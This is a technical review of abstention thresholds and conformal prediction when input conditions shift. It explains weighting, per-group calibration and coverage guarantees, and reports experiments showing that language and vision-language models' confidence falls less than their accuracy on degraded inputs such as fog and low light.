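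To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a second program, called a calibrator, to predict whether the model's answer was right. It used the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from an unfamiliar collection other than the one used in the test. The table gives answer rates averaged over all 20 pairings of collections.

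| Confidence score | Answer rate at 80% accuracy | Answer rate at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Detector of unfamiliar questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Best possible | 74.9% | 66.6% |

About two-thirds of the calibrator's gain at 80% accuracy came without any unfamiliar training data. Passage length mattered a good deal, and without it the full calibrator's answer rate fell to 51.7%. Length differs between collections, so it roughly indicated the condition. The detector of unfamiliar questions did worst because it withheld too many correct answers.

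The calibrator's advantage almost disappeared when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. The model's own probabilities rank answers fairly well within one kind of question but are less reliable for comparing answers across kinds.

Accuracy by source is less encouraging. At 80% accuracy overall, the calibrated system was right on 89% of the SQuAD questions it answered, but only 60% of the unfamiliar questions it answered. It answered about 76% of SQuAD questions, up from 59% with the model's own probabilities, and about 36% of unfamiliar ones, almost the same as before (calculated from the published shares). The improvement came mostly from answering more of the familiar questions.

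### Thresholds set in advance

Kamath and colleagues used the test results to calculate what share of questions the model could answer at 80% accuracy. A deployed system has to set its threshold beforehand, using calibration questions with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a common procedure. The developer measures the error rate at each possible threshold, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the threshold that allows the most answers while still meeting the target. The result depends on new questions resembling the calibration questions, as do the guarantees of conformal prediction.

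*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set an abstention threshold on one half of a test set. The threshold transferred well to the other half, where the abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the intended rate on average.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested whether thresholds for abstaining still limit errors when more of the questions are hard. They set the thresholds for a maximum error rate of 10% on school science questions, split equally between easy, medium and hard. When they raised the share of hard questions to one-half, the error rate over 500 trials exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 9% to 11% when the mix stayed the same. Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%, so many of the breaches were small.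 Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced the share of trials over the limit to 0% for Qwen, 0% for Llama and 11% for Gemma.

That test partly favours separate thresholds, because Salem and colleagues sorted the questions by the same confidence score that the thresholds used. When they sorted the questions by another model's confidence instead, the single threshold failed in 31% to 39% of trials and the separate thresholds in 2% to 7%. Like multicalibration, separate thresholds cover only groups that someone has defined, and the software must also recognise those groups.

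Changing the prompt raised the error rate more. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step. The model abstained more, with its answer rate falling from 87% to 67%, but not nearly enough to keep its error rate from rising from 7% to 20%. Setting a new threshold with the new prompt returned the error rate to 7% but reduced the answer rate to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally had almost no effect.

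Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested models that choose from a list of options, such as categories for bank customers' requests. They ran 27 tests per model, covering nine changes with three training runs each, and set a target error rate of 10%. When the confidence score was the probability of the model's top option, Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the target in 15 tests and the larger Qwen3-4B in five. A learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two reduced these counts to five and three. As in Kamath and colleagues' experiment, the data used to train the score included some unfamiliar tasks that were not in the test.

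On two of the changed tasks, which involved bank requests and financial tweets, the smaller model had no useful confidence threshold. Even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident in, 30% to 60% were wrong, so it could meet a 10% error target only by answering almost nothing.

A threshold can still work after conditions change. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual texts and applied them to another, and error rates stayed roughly on target, possibly because both collections test factual writing. The models that Salem and Saeed tested have at most 8 billion parameters, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the much larger systems now in use. But the arithmetic of changing mixes applies to models of any size.

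### Gaps between groups

Abstention can also make a model's accuracy less even across groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied five image and text datasets in which models had learned misleading shortcuts. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose illness may have gone undiagnosed.

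In all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose less, and sometimes fell. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Jones and colleagues raised the threshold for answering until the model answered half of all cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

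They explain the fall by giving each answer a signed confidence, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers nearest zero. Suppose the signed confidences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in another. Without abstention, the model is right 69% of the time in the first group and 31% in the second. With a threshold of 1, accuracy rises to 82% in the first group and falls to 18% in the second. A model that is usually wrong about a group can therefore be least accurate there when it is most confident.

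Images taken on foggy nights can be such a group. If fog makes pedestrians look like empty road, a stricter confidence threshold may leave mostly the cases in which the system is confidently wrong. Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training models to minimise error in the group with the highest error instead of on average. Abstention then helped every group, but this training needs examples labelled by group.

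### Better confidence scores

Other researchers have tried to improve the confidence score itself. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a theorem in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. It implies that the best score for an input x is a likelihood ratio:

score(x) = p(x | the model is right) / p(x | the model is wrong)

Among rules that withhold the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to the odds that the answer is right, so it ranks cases in the same order as Chow's rule. Under covariate shift, the odds for each picture stay the same, so the ideal order does too, but a threshold chosen to meet an error target may need to change.

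Nobody can observe the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it from training images. They store the classifier's internal representation of each image, with separate sets for images it labelled correctly and incorrectly. A new image gets a high score if it is close to the correct set and far from the incorrect set. They then add to this score the gap between the classifier's two highest raw scores.

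Heng and Soh tested this on photographs mixed with sketches, artistic renditions and digitally corrupted copies. Because it includes corrupted copies, it is one of the few abstention tests that vary the quality of the input. On a mixture of clean and corrupted images, the error rate of the image model CLIP, averaged over all answer rates, was 15.1% with its top probability as the score and 11.3% with the combined method. The simplest part of the method, the gap between the two highest raw scores, gave an error rate of 12.6% on its own, which is about two-thirds of the improvement. On product reviews from unfamiliar sources, the best combination lowered the average error rate only from 13.9% to 13.6%. Heng and Soh leave large language models to future work. Their measure assesses only how well the scores rank cases, so the results don't establish whether a threshold set on clean images would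 keep its error rate on corrupted ones.

Developers can instead train a language model to abstain. One such method, TruthRL, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues compared it with abstaining whenever semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies between several answers to one question, exceeded a threshold. When both methods answered the same share of questions, 84.3% of those TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. TruthRL had a lower error rate only because its training had also taught the model to answer more questions correctly.

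Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy alone and used a separate threshold to decide when to abstain. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, this gave error rates 1.5 to 9.4 points lower than three methods that train models to abstain. The threshold can also be adjusted after training, whereas TruthRL's answer rate barely changed even after retraining with different rewards. An operator who learned that conditions had worsened could raise the threshold at once.

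### What an abstention leaves unsaid

When a model abstains, the user learns that one answer is doubtful but not which condition is responsible. The user's best response often depends on the condition. Someone with a blurred photograph can take a new one, while someone with a question outside the model's knowledge needs a different source.

Low confidence is a weak guide to why a model is unsure. Kamath and colleagues tried to use it to identify questions that the accompanying passage did not answer. Their calibrator scored 54%, against 49% for always giving the most common response. A model can be unsure because the answer is missing or because it is bad at that kind of question, and a single confidence score does not distinguish between the two.

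Counting abstentions by condition helps only a little. The example system's error rate among answered cases is 5% in clear weather and 40% in fog, but it abstains on 20% of clear cases and 30% of foggy ones. An operator who used weather records to compare only the abstention rates would think fog was a minor problem.

A separate detector can report that conditions have changed, but the change may not lower accuracy. Saeed and colleagues detected 95% to 99% of shifts in how often each answer was the correct one by comparing the model's recent answers with its usual ones, but those shifts did not lower accuracy. A score based only on how far each input lay from familiar data detected errors at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger.

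Abstention also comes too late for planning, because the system has to receive the foggy picture before it can decline to label it.

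## What can conformal methods guarantee when conditions change?

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", where an abstaining model would give none. The set contains the correct answer with a probability the developer chooses, called coverage. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but it assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If fog becomes more common, coverage can fall far below its target. Weighting the calibration data can restore coverage on average, and calibrating each condition separately can restore it within each condition. Both methods need data from the new condition.

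### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and n separate calibration cases with known answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
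2. Calculate the score of the correct answer for every calibration case.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 calibration images and wants 90% coverage. The threshold is the 901st-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, each set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. On a clear picture where the model gives "pedestrian" 0.92, the set has one label. On a foggy picture of a pedestrian, the model might give 0.41 to "cyclist", 0.25 to "pedestrian", 0.14 to "road sign" and less than 0.1 to anything else. The set then contains only "cyclist" and misses the correct label.

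The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The conformal guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new case's correct answer is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions among all the scores, so it falls in the first 901 with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This holds however accurate the model is, but a poor model will need larger prediction sets.

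### When fog becomes more common

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 calibration images are foggy, and the threshold of 0.7 covers 95% of clear cases and 45% of foggy ones. Average coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%, the guaranteed level. If foggy images rise to half of all cases, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for a covariate shift like this one. They give each calibration case a weight, called a likelihood ratio:

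w(x) = how common x is among new cases / how common x is among calibration cases

A clear image has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a foggy one has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The method then finds the score at which the calibration cases at or below it hold 90% of the total weight. For a new input x, calibration case i has this share of the total:

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The new case also has a share, w(x) divided by the same total. Its true score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite.

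In the example, the 900 clear images have a total weight of 500, and so do the 100 foggy ones. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 covers 98% of clear cases and 82% of foggy ones. The calibration cases below it then weigh 490 + 410 = 900 out of 1,000, so 0.8 is roughly the weighted threshold (the new case's own weight raises it very slightly). When half of all cases are foggy, coverage is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 90%. The set for the foggy picture becomes "cyclist or pedestrian", which is right.

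The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α under covariate shift for any model and any score, provided the weights are correct. The proof treats all 1,001 cases as known, but not which one is new. Without a shift, each case is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the probability that the cases occur with a particular one as the new case is the product of all 1,001 ordinary probabilities, multiplied by that case's weight w. The product of the ordinary probabilities is the same whichever case is new, so each case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight. A foggy image is nine times as likely to be the new case as a clear one. The new score is therefore like a random draw from the weighted scores, and at least 90% of such draws fall at or below the weighted threshold.

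Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using conformal prediction to put an interval around each predicted loudness. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time when the mix of cases stayed the same and 82.2% when it changed. Weighting with the true ratios brought coverage back to 90.8%. These are averages over 5,000 random splits of the data, and coverage varied more from split to split with weighting.

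It varied more because a few heavy cases dominate the weighted threshold. A common rule of thumb gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the fog example this is about 360, so the shift has cost the developer nearly two-thirds of the 1,000 images.

### A separate threshold for each condition

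The weighted threshold still covers only 82% of foggy cases. To reach 90% in fog as well, the developer can use Mondrian conformal prediction, which here means setting one threshold from the clear images and another from the foggy ones. New foggy cases are exchangeable with the foggy calibration cases, so the guarantee applies within fog, however common fog is.

| Thresholds | Coverage in clear weather | Coverage in fog | Average, 10% fog | Average, 50% fog |
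|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, unweighted | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% |
| One, weighted for 50% fog | 98% | 82% | 96% | 90% |
| One for each condition | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The threshold for fog is the 91st of the 100 foggy scores. If that is 0.9, the set for the foggy picture grows to "cyclist, pedestrian or road sign". With coverage at 90% in both conditions, the larger sets show that the model is less able to tell the possibilities apart in fog. The developer could publish the average set size for each condition in advance. This would show that fog makes the task harder, but it would not give the model's accuracy in fog.

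Like separate abstention thresholds, separate conformal thresholds require a fog detector. The guarantee applies to images the detector labels foggy, and a foggy image mistaken for a clear one gets a prediction set that is too small. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proves a coverage guarantee for a method that infers the group with a classifier, but only if that classifier is multicalibrated, so the main model's guarantee depends on the quality of the detector.

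### Why no method can cover every input equally well

A method with 90% coverage in fog may still have 97% coverage in haze and 70% in dense fog. Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every individual input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee must output intervals of infinite average length.

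The calibration data almost never contain an exact copy of a given photograph. Unless we assume that similar photographs have similar answers, the 1,000 calibration images are no evidence about this one, and the prediction set has to allow for any answer. Grouping photographs by a condition such as fog avoids this problem because the same condition recurs in many photographs.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a range of guarantees between the average and the impossible ideal. They start from an equivalence. Let C be 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is 90% at every input exactly when

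E[ f(X) × (C − 0.9) ] = 0 for every function f

This is average coverage if f is 1 everywhere, and coverage in fog if f is 1 in fog and 0 elsewhere. Any nonnegative f also describes a covariate shift, in which inputs with high values of f become more common. Equal coverage at every input is therefore equivalent to correct coverage under every covariate shift. Gibbs and colleagues choose a smaller family of functions and guarantee coverage simultaneously under all the shifts those functions describe.

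Their groups can overlap, so a developer can list fog, night and rain without a separate category for each combination. Mondrian calibration requires every case to belong to exactly one group. In the simpler version of the new method, coverage within a group is at least the target, and exceeds it by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × share of cases in the group)

With a 90% target, 1,000 calibration cases and four groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of cases is between 90% and 94%. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper bound is 40 points above the target, so coverage could be 100% and the prediction sets too large to be useful. A randomised version of the method achieves the target exactly.

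For very broad families of shifts, the method again cannot guarantee exact coverage, but it can estimate how far coverage will miss its target under a given shift. In a simulated example, the estimates matched the observed coverage. This is close to reporting a weak condition in advance, although the method estimates coverage rather than accuracy, and someone must first describe the shift.

### Getting the weights right

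Developers rarely know the likelihood ratios, but they can estimate them by collecting new inputs and training a second classifier to tell these from calibration inputs. The new inputs don't need correct answers. If the classifier assigns probability p that an input is new, the input's estimated weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). In the wing-noise test, weights from each of two such classifiers gave average coverage of 91.0%. That data had only five input variables, while an image or a prompt has thousands.

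Lei and Candès showed that errors in the weights can reduce coverage by at most half the average error (cited in Pournaderi, 2026, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*). Suppose a developer sets the weights for 30% fog when the true figure is 50%. The weights are then off by 0.22 for clear images and 2 for foggy ones, so the average error over the calibration data is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. Coverage could therefore fall by up to 20 points, which lowers the guarantee from 90% to 70%.

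The calibration data must also include the new condition. If only one of the 1,000 images were foggy but half of new cases were, that image would have a weight of 500. A new foggy image would have the same weight, which is a third of the total. The threshold would then be infinite, and the set would contain every label, making it correct but useless. If the data contained no foggy images at all, there would be none to weight, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

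*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) deals with this problem by leaving out new cases that have no counterpart in the calibration data. Its method, kernel mean matching, weights the calibration cases so that they resemble the new cases on average, with no weight above 30. A selective version also decides which new cases to keep. The paper tests the method by predicting properties such as toxicity in five collections of molecules, using the 15% of molecules most unlike the rest as the test set. The table gives the average gap between target and actual coverage, in percentage points, across targets from 50% to 90%.

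| Collection | No weights | Weights from a classifier | Matching | Selective matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Poor weights can make results worse, as the classifier's weights did on the HIV collection. Selective matching had the smallest gap everywhere, but it made predictions for only half of the test molecules, so part of its advantage comes from skipping the hardest cases. It still missed its targets on BBB-Martins by an average of 21 points. When it skips a molecule, though, the user learns that the molecule is unlike anything in the calibration data.

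The problem is harder for an operator whose system must also answer a minimum share of cases. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied guarantees that both limit the error rate and set a minimum answer rate. It proved that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can find every achievable guarantee, however much data it has. In simulations, the paper's procedure issued a guarantee in 583 of 1,024 settings with the true weights, but in only eight with estimated ones. None of these guarantees was false. When a question-answering system was moved from Wikipedia passages to news articles, the procedure issued no guarantee.

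Some shifts result from the system's own choices, as when a model selects which experiment to run next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal guarantees exist in principle for such data. The general method requires knowing the full probability distribution and calculating over every possible ordering of the cases. Twenty cases have more than two quintillion orderings, so the practical versions rely on simplifying assumptions. The paper also describes adaptive conformal prediction, which raises the threshold after it observes misses. This method needs no weights, but its guarantee applies only over the long run, so it may not prevent excess misses on the first foggy night.

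### Unlucky calibration samples

The 90% guarantee applies to average coverage over all the calibration samples a developer might have collected. A developer has only one sample, and Pournaderi notes that coverage is below target for about half of the possible samples. The standard deviation of coverage around 90% is about three percentage points in fog with 100 foggy calibration images, and one point in clear conditions with 900 clear images.

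The solution is to aim higher, for example by setting the threshold for 93% to be 95% sure of at least 90%. With weighting, the necessary margin depends on how uneven the weights are. In an example from Pournaderi, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data but 1% of new cases, so each member gets a weight of about 21. Under older bounds, the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. The new bound uses the average weight of the most heavily weighted 5% of new cases, which is 5.2, so the set counts as only about five times smaller. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to estimated weights, but only when the weights follow a formula with a fixed number of parameters.

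Separate thresholds are unreliable for small groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) predicts the course of Alzheimer's disease. One version of separate calibration left 71% of its high-risk subgroups below their target coverage, and in one rare subgroup the interval was a fifth as wide as with a shared threshold. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) divided people into 12 groups by race and education. A shared threshold with a 90% target gave coverage from 86.7% to 92.3% across the groups, and separate thresholds widened the gap between groups.

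With many groups, some are likely to exceed their error limits by chance. Salem and colleagues point out that setting a separate threshold for each group does not guarantee that all groups will stay within their limits at once. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its limit, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

### Set size on corrupted images

Separate thresholds give larger sets in fog because they are set using foggy images with known answers. A threshold set on clean images may also give larger sets on bad ones, but nothing guarantees it. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three families of models that match images to text, using pictures with noise, compression or motion blur. As the corruption worsened from mild to severe, coverage fell from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP, from 88.4% to 75.6%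 for OpenCLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP, against a 90% target. The sets also grew, to between 146 and 271 labels under the heaviest noise. This growth did signal trouble, but it was too small to keep coverage at 90%.

In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), by contrast, the sets were smaller on the harder images. With a threshold from clean images, they averaged 1.3 labels and covered 60% of the correct answers when contrast was moderately reduced. When contrast was severely reduced, they averaged 0.3 labels and covered 5%, and three-quarters of them were empty. This can happen when the threshold is a minimum probability for each label and the model spreads its probability over so many labels that none reaches it. A user who looked only at average set size would think the worst images were the easiest. Counting the empty sets would correct this impression.

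### Language models

For language models, researchers have mostly changed the subject of the questions or the way the model runs, not the quality of the input. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models were below it on more than half.

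Lin and colleagues then weighted the calibration questions. A separate program converted each question into 384 numbers representing its meaning, and a classifier used these numbers to estimate the likelihood ratios. A very unfamiliar question could have a weight so large that its set would contain every answer, so they replaced the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration data. Weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models, made the sets modestly larger, and helped most where unweighted coverage was lowest.

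The replacement also weakens the theorem, because coverage can now fall short by an amount that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two subjects. Nobody can measure that difference without correct answers from the new subject. The method also needs a batch of questions from the new subject, so it can't react to the first unfamiliar question. Lin and colleagues warn users not to read larger sets as evidence that the model has become reliable.

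Weighting assumes that the model treats the same question as it did before. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions the same and changed two settings in eight small models: temperature, which makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Because the mix of questions stays the same, every likelihood ratio is 1 and weighting by input changes nothing.

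*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) changed what the models saw before answering. In the worst case, all the other models in the group had given the same wrong answer.

| What changed after calibration | Target | Coverage without the change | Coverage after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, on MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90% | 90.2% | 63.9% on average, 50.8% at worst |
| Settings, on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 90% | 91.2% | 82.7% on average, 78.9% at worst |
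| Settings, on DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90% | 90.1% | 86.3% on average, 82.7% at worst |
| Other models unanimously wrong | 90% | 90.0% | 73.9% |
| Other models unanimously wrong | 95% | 95.0% | 86.4% |

The figures for settings come from models that were calibrated at other settings and then run at low temperature and low precision. Low temperature concentrates probability on the model's first choice, so a correct answer ranked second gets less probability and can drop out of the prediction set. Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage in nearly all cases by calibrating at all 12 combinations of settings and using the highest of the 12 thresholds, which made the prediction sets larger. This method works only for settings that the developer has listed in advance.

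Conformal methods can also filter longer answers by removing individual claims until the rest are true with a chosen probability. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that such a filter lost its guarantee when the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims came from another model. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) used a separate threshold for each group of questions. Coverage in each group was close to target on average over 100 runs but varied widely from run to run. Merging similar groups into eight clusters made coverage steadier, but it was no longer exactly on target. A developer with little data on each condition therefore has to choose between coverage that is closer to target on average and coverage that varies less.

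## Does a language model's confidence fall when its input gets worse?

In most experiments, a model's confidence falls much less than its accuracy when the input gets worse, and in a few it rises. If confidence fell in step with accuracy, developers would have less need to collect data from each new condition. Researchers have tested damaged images, misspelled text, noisy speech and very long prompts. They measure both the confidence a model states and its internal confidence, which they compute from the probabilities it assigns to its own words.

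### Blur, noise and compression

In an early experiment, *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models, all now old, were GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers added electronic noise, blur or JPEG compression to photographs at five levels of severity, then asked the models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. On 36 easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as severity rose, while stated confidence hardly changed. On 29 harder questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more clearly. In one example, GPT-4 Vision found the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After a little noise was added, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

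The models could also refuse to answer, and they did so more often when the corruption was severe. GPT-4 Vision refused blurred images far more often than the other two models and had the lowest calibration error. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, because Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refused questions from both accuracy and calibration. The models recognised heavy blur more readily than noise, which they sometimes mistook for the dots of a pointillist painting, so some of the overconfidence came from failing to detect the corruption.

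A model can also keep the same answer but assign it a lower probability, which a user who sees only the answer won't notice. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 kinds of image corruption and found cases of this "silent degradation". They also found models becoming overconfident in wrong answers. They selected images on which corruption changes the models' predictions, so these failures may be less common in ordinary use.

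### Dark photographs

Borszukovszki and colleagues had no access to the three models' internal probabilities. Ferdous had this access for two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which chose the name of a dish from four options. Ferdous tested them on the clear photographs described earlier and on versions with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation or reduced resolution, each at three severities. Each model saw 100 photographs in each of the 19 conditions, for a total of 3,800 predictions.

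Qwen2-VL was at least 87% accurate under five of the six degradations, at every severity. On the darkest photographs, with brightness cut to 15% and noise added, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 2.9 percentage points, to 87%, and its internal confidence fell by 5.7 points.

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
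|---|---|---|---|
| Mild low light | 99% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |

In the milder conditions, internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well and stated confidence did so poorly. In severe low light, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, but the 95% intervals overlap widely and the one for internal confidence includes chance. SmolVLM also failed in severe low light, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 42% while its internal confidence fell only from 94% to 84%. It gave a usable stated confidence in only one of 15 trial attempts.

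Ferdous also tried to correct Qwen2-VL's stated confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by a single number, the temperature. On clear photographs, the model was slightly underconfident and the best temperature was 0.5. Dividing the log-odds by 0.5 squares the odds, so a confidence of 90% (9 to 1) becomes 98.8% (81 to 1). This reduced the calibration error on clear photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. But in severe low light, it raised the stated confidence from 87% to about 98%, and the error grew from 0.650 to 0.756. No single temperature could have worked in both conditions, because the stated confidence was almost the same in each while accuracy differed by 77 points.

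The experiment used one set of photographs and one prompt template per model. Qwen2-VL's template contained a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may have led the model to give similar numbers.

The 22% accuracy figure is also in doubt, because a follow-up paper, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), reports 60% for the same model at the same severity of low light. The follow-up credits replies that consist only of a dish's name, which may account for part of the difference, but Ferdous does not explain the discrepancy. A fall to 60% would still be several times larger than the reported falls in confidence.

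The follow-up added a larger model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and compared it with a copy of the 2B model, both stored at low precision to save memory. Averaged over the conditions, the AUROC of internal confidence rose from 0.80 in the smaller model to 0.98 in the larger, while that of stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. In low light, the larger model's stated confidence was still close to chance, at 0.51 to 0.56.

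Ferdous then set a threshold on internal confidence so that each model answered 90% of the clear photographs, and used the same threshold for the degraded ones. In severe low light, the 7B model answered 39% of the photographs and got them all right, while the 2B model answered 48% and got 88% of those right. In severe glare, the 2B model answered 65% and got 82% of those right. An operator of the 7B model would see the answer rate fall from 90% to 39% and know that something had changed. But the 7B model's accuracy in severe low light was 80% without a threshold, so about two-thirds of the answers it withheld were right. It also gave only 39 answers in that condition, so its true error rate when it answers could still be as high as about 7%.

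Other models of that size may not have such a useful signal. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the internal confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from the next generation of the same family, was almost constant at 0.999 on a standard set of questions about photographs.

### Fog measured in metres

Severity levels such as "3 out of 5" have no physical meaning, so an operator can't compare them with the weather. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, instead simulated fog with a chosen visibility in metres. For each point in a photograph they estimated the distance z and mixed the light from the scene with light from the fog:

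light in the image = t × scene light + (1 − t) × fog light, where t = e^(−3.912 z / V)

V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object's contrast falls to 2%. For a point 14 metres away, t is 42% when V is 62.5 metres and 3% when V is 15.6 metres.

Five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters had to identify an object inside a red box, again from four options. The table shows two of them. Fauzan and Surya tested Qwen3-VL-2B on 1,000 photographs and Qwen3-VL-4B on 400 of these.

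| Visibility | 2B accuracy | 2B internal | 2B stated | 4B accuracy | 4B internal | 4B stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 94% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 74% | 92% | 85% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 41% | 85% | 72% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 31% | 84% | 61% |

In the thickest fog, the models did no better than on a plain grey rectangle. The 2B model's stated confidence averaged 90% on the grey rectangle too.

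Average stated confidence still puts the levels of fog in roughly the right order. Across the clear photographs and all eight levels of fog, its correlation with accuracy is 0.99 for both models (calculated from the published averages). The mean gap between confidence and accuracy is 24 points for the 2B model and 13 for the 4B model. An operator who averaged hundreds of answers could notice even the 2B model's five-point fall in confidence, but someone with one photograph would learn almost nothing from a confidence of 90%. For another model, InternVL3.5-2B, stated confidence rose from 90% to 93% as accuracy fell from 98% to 24%.

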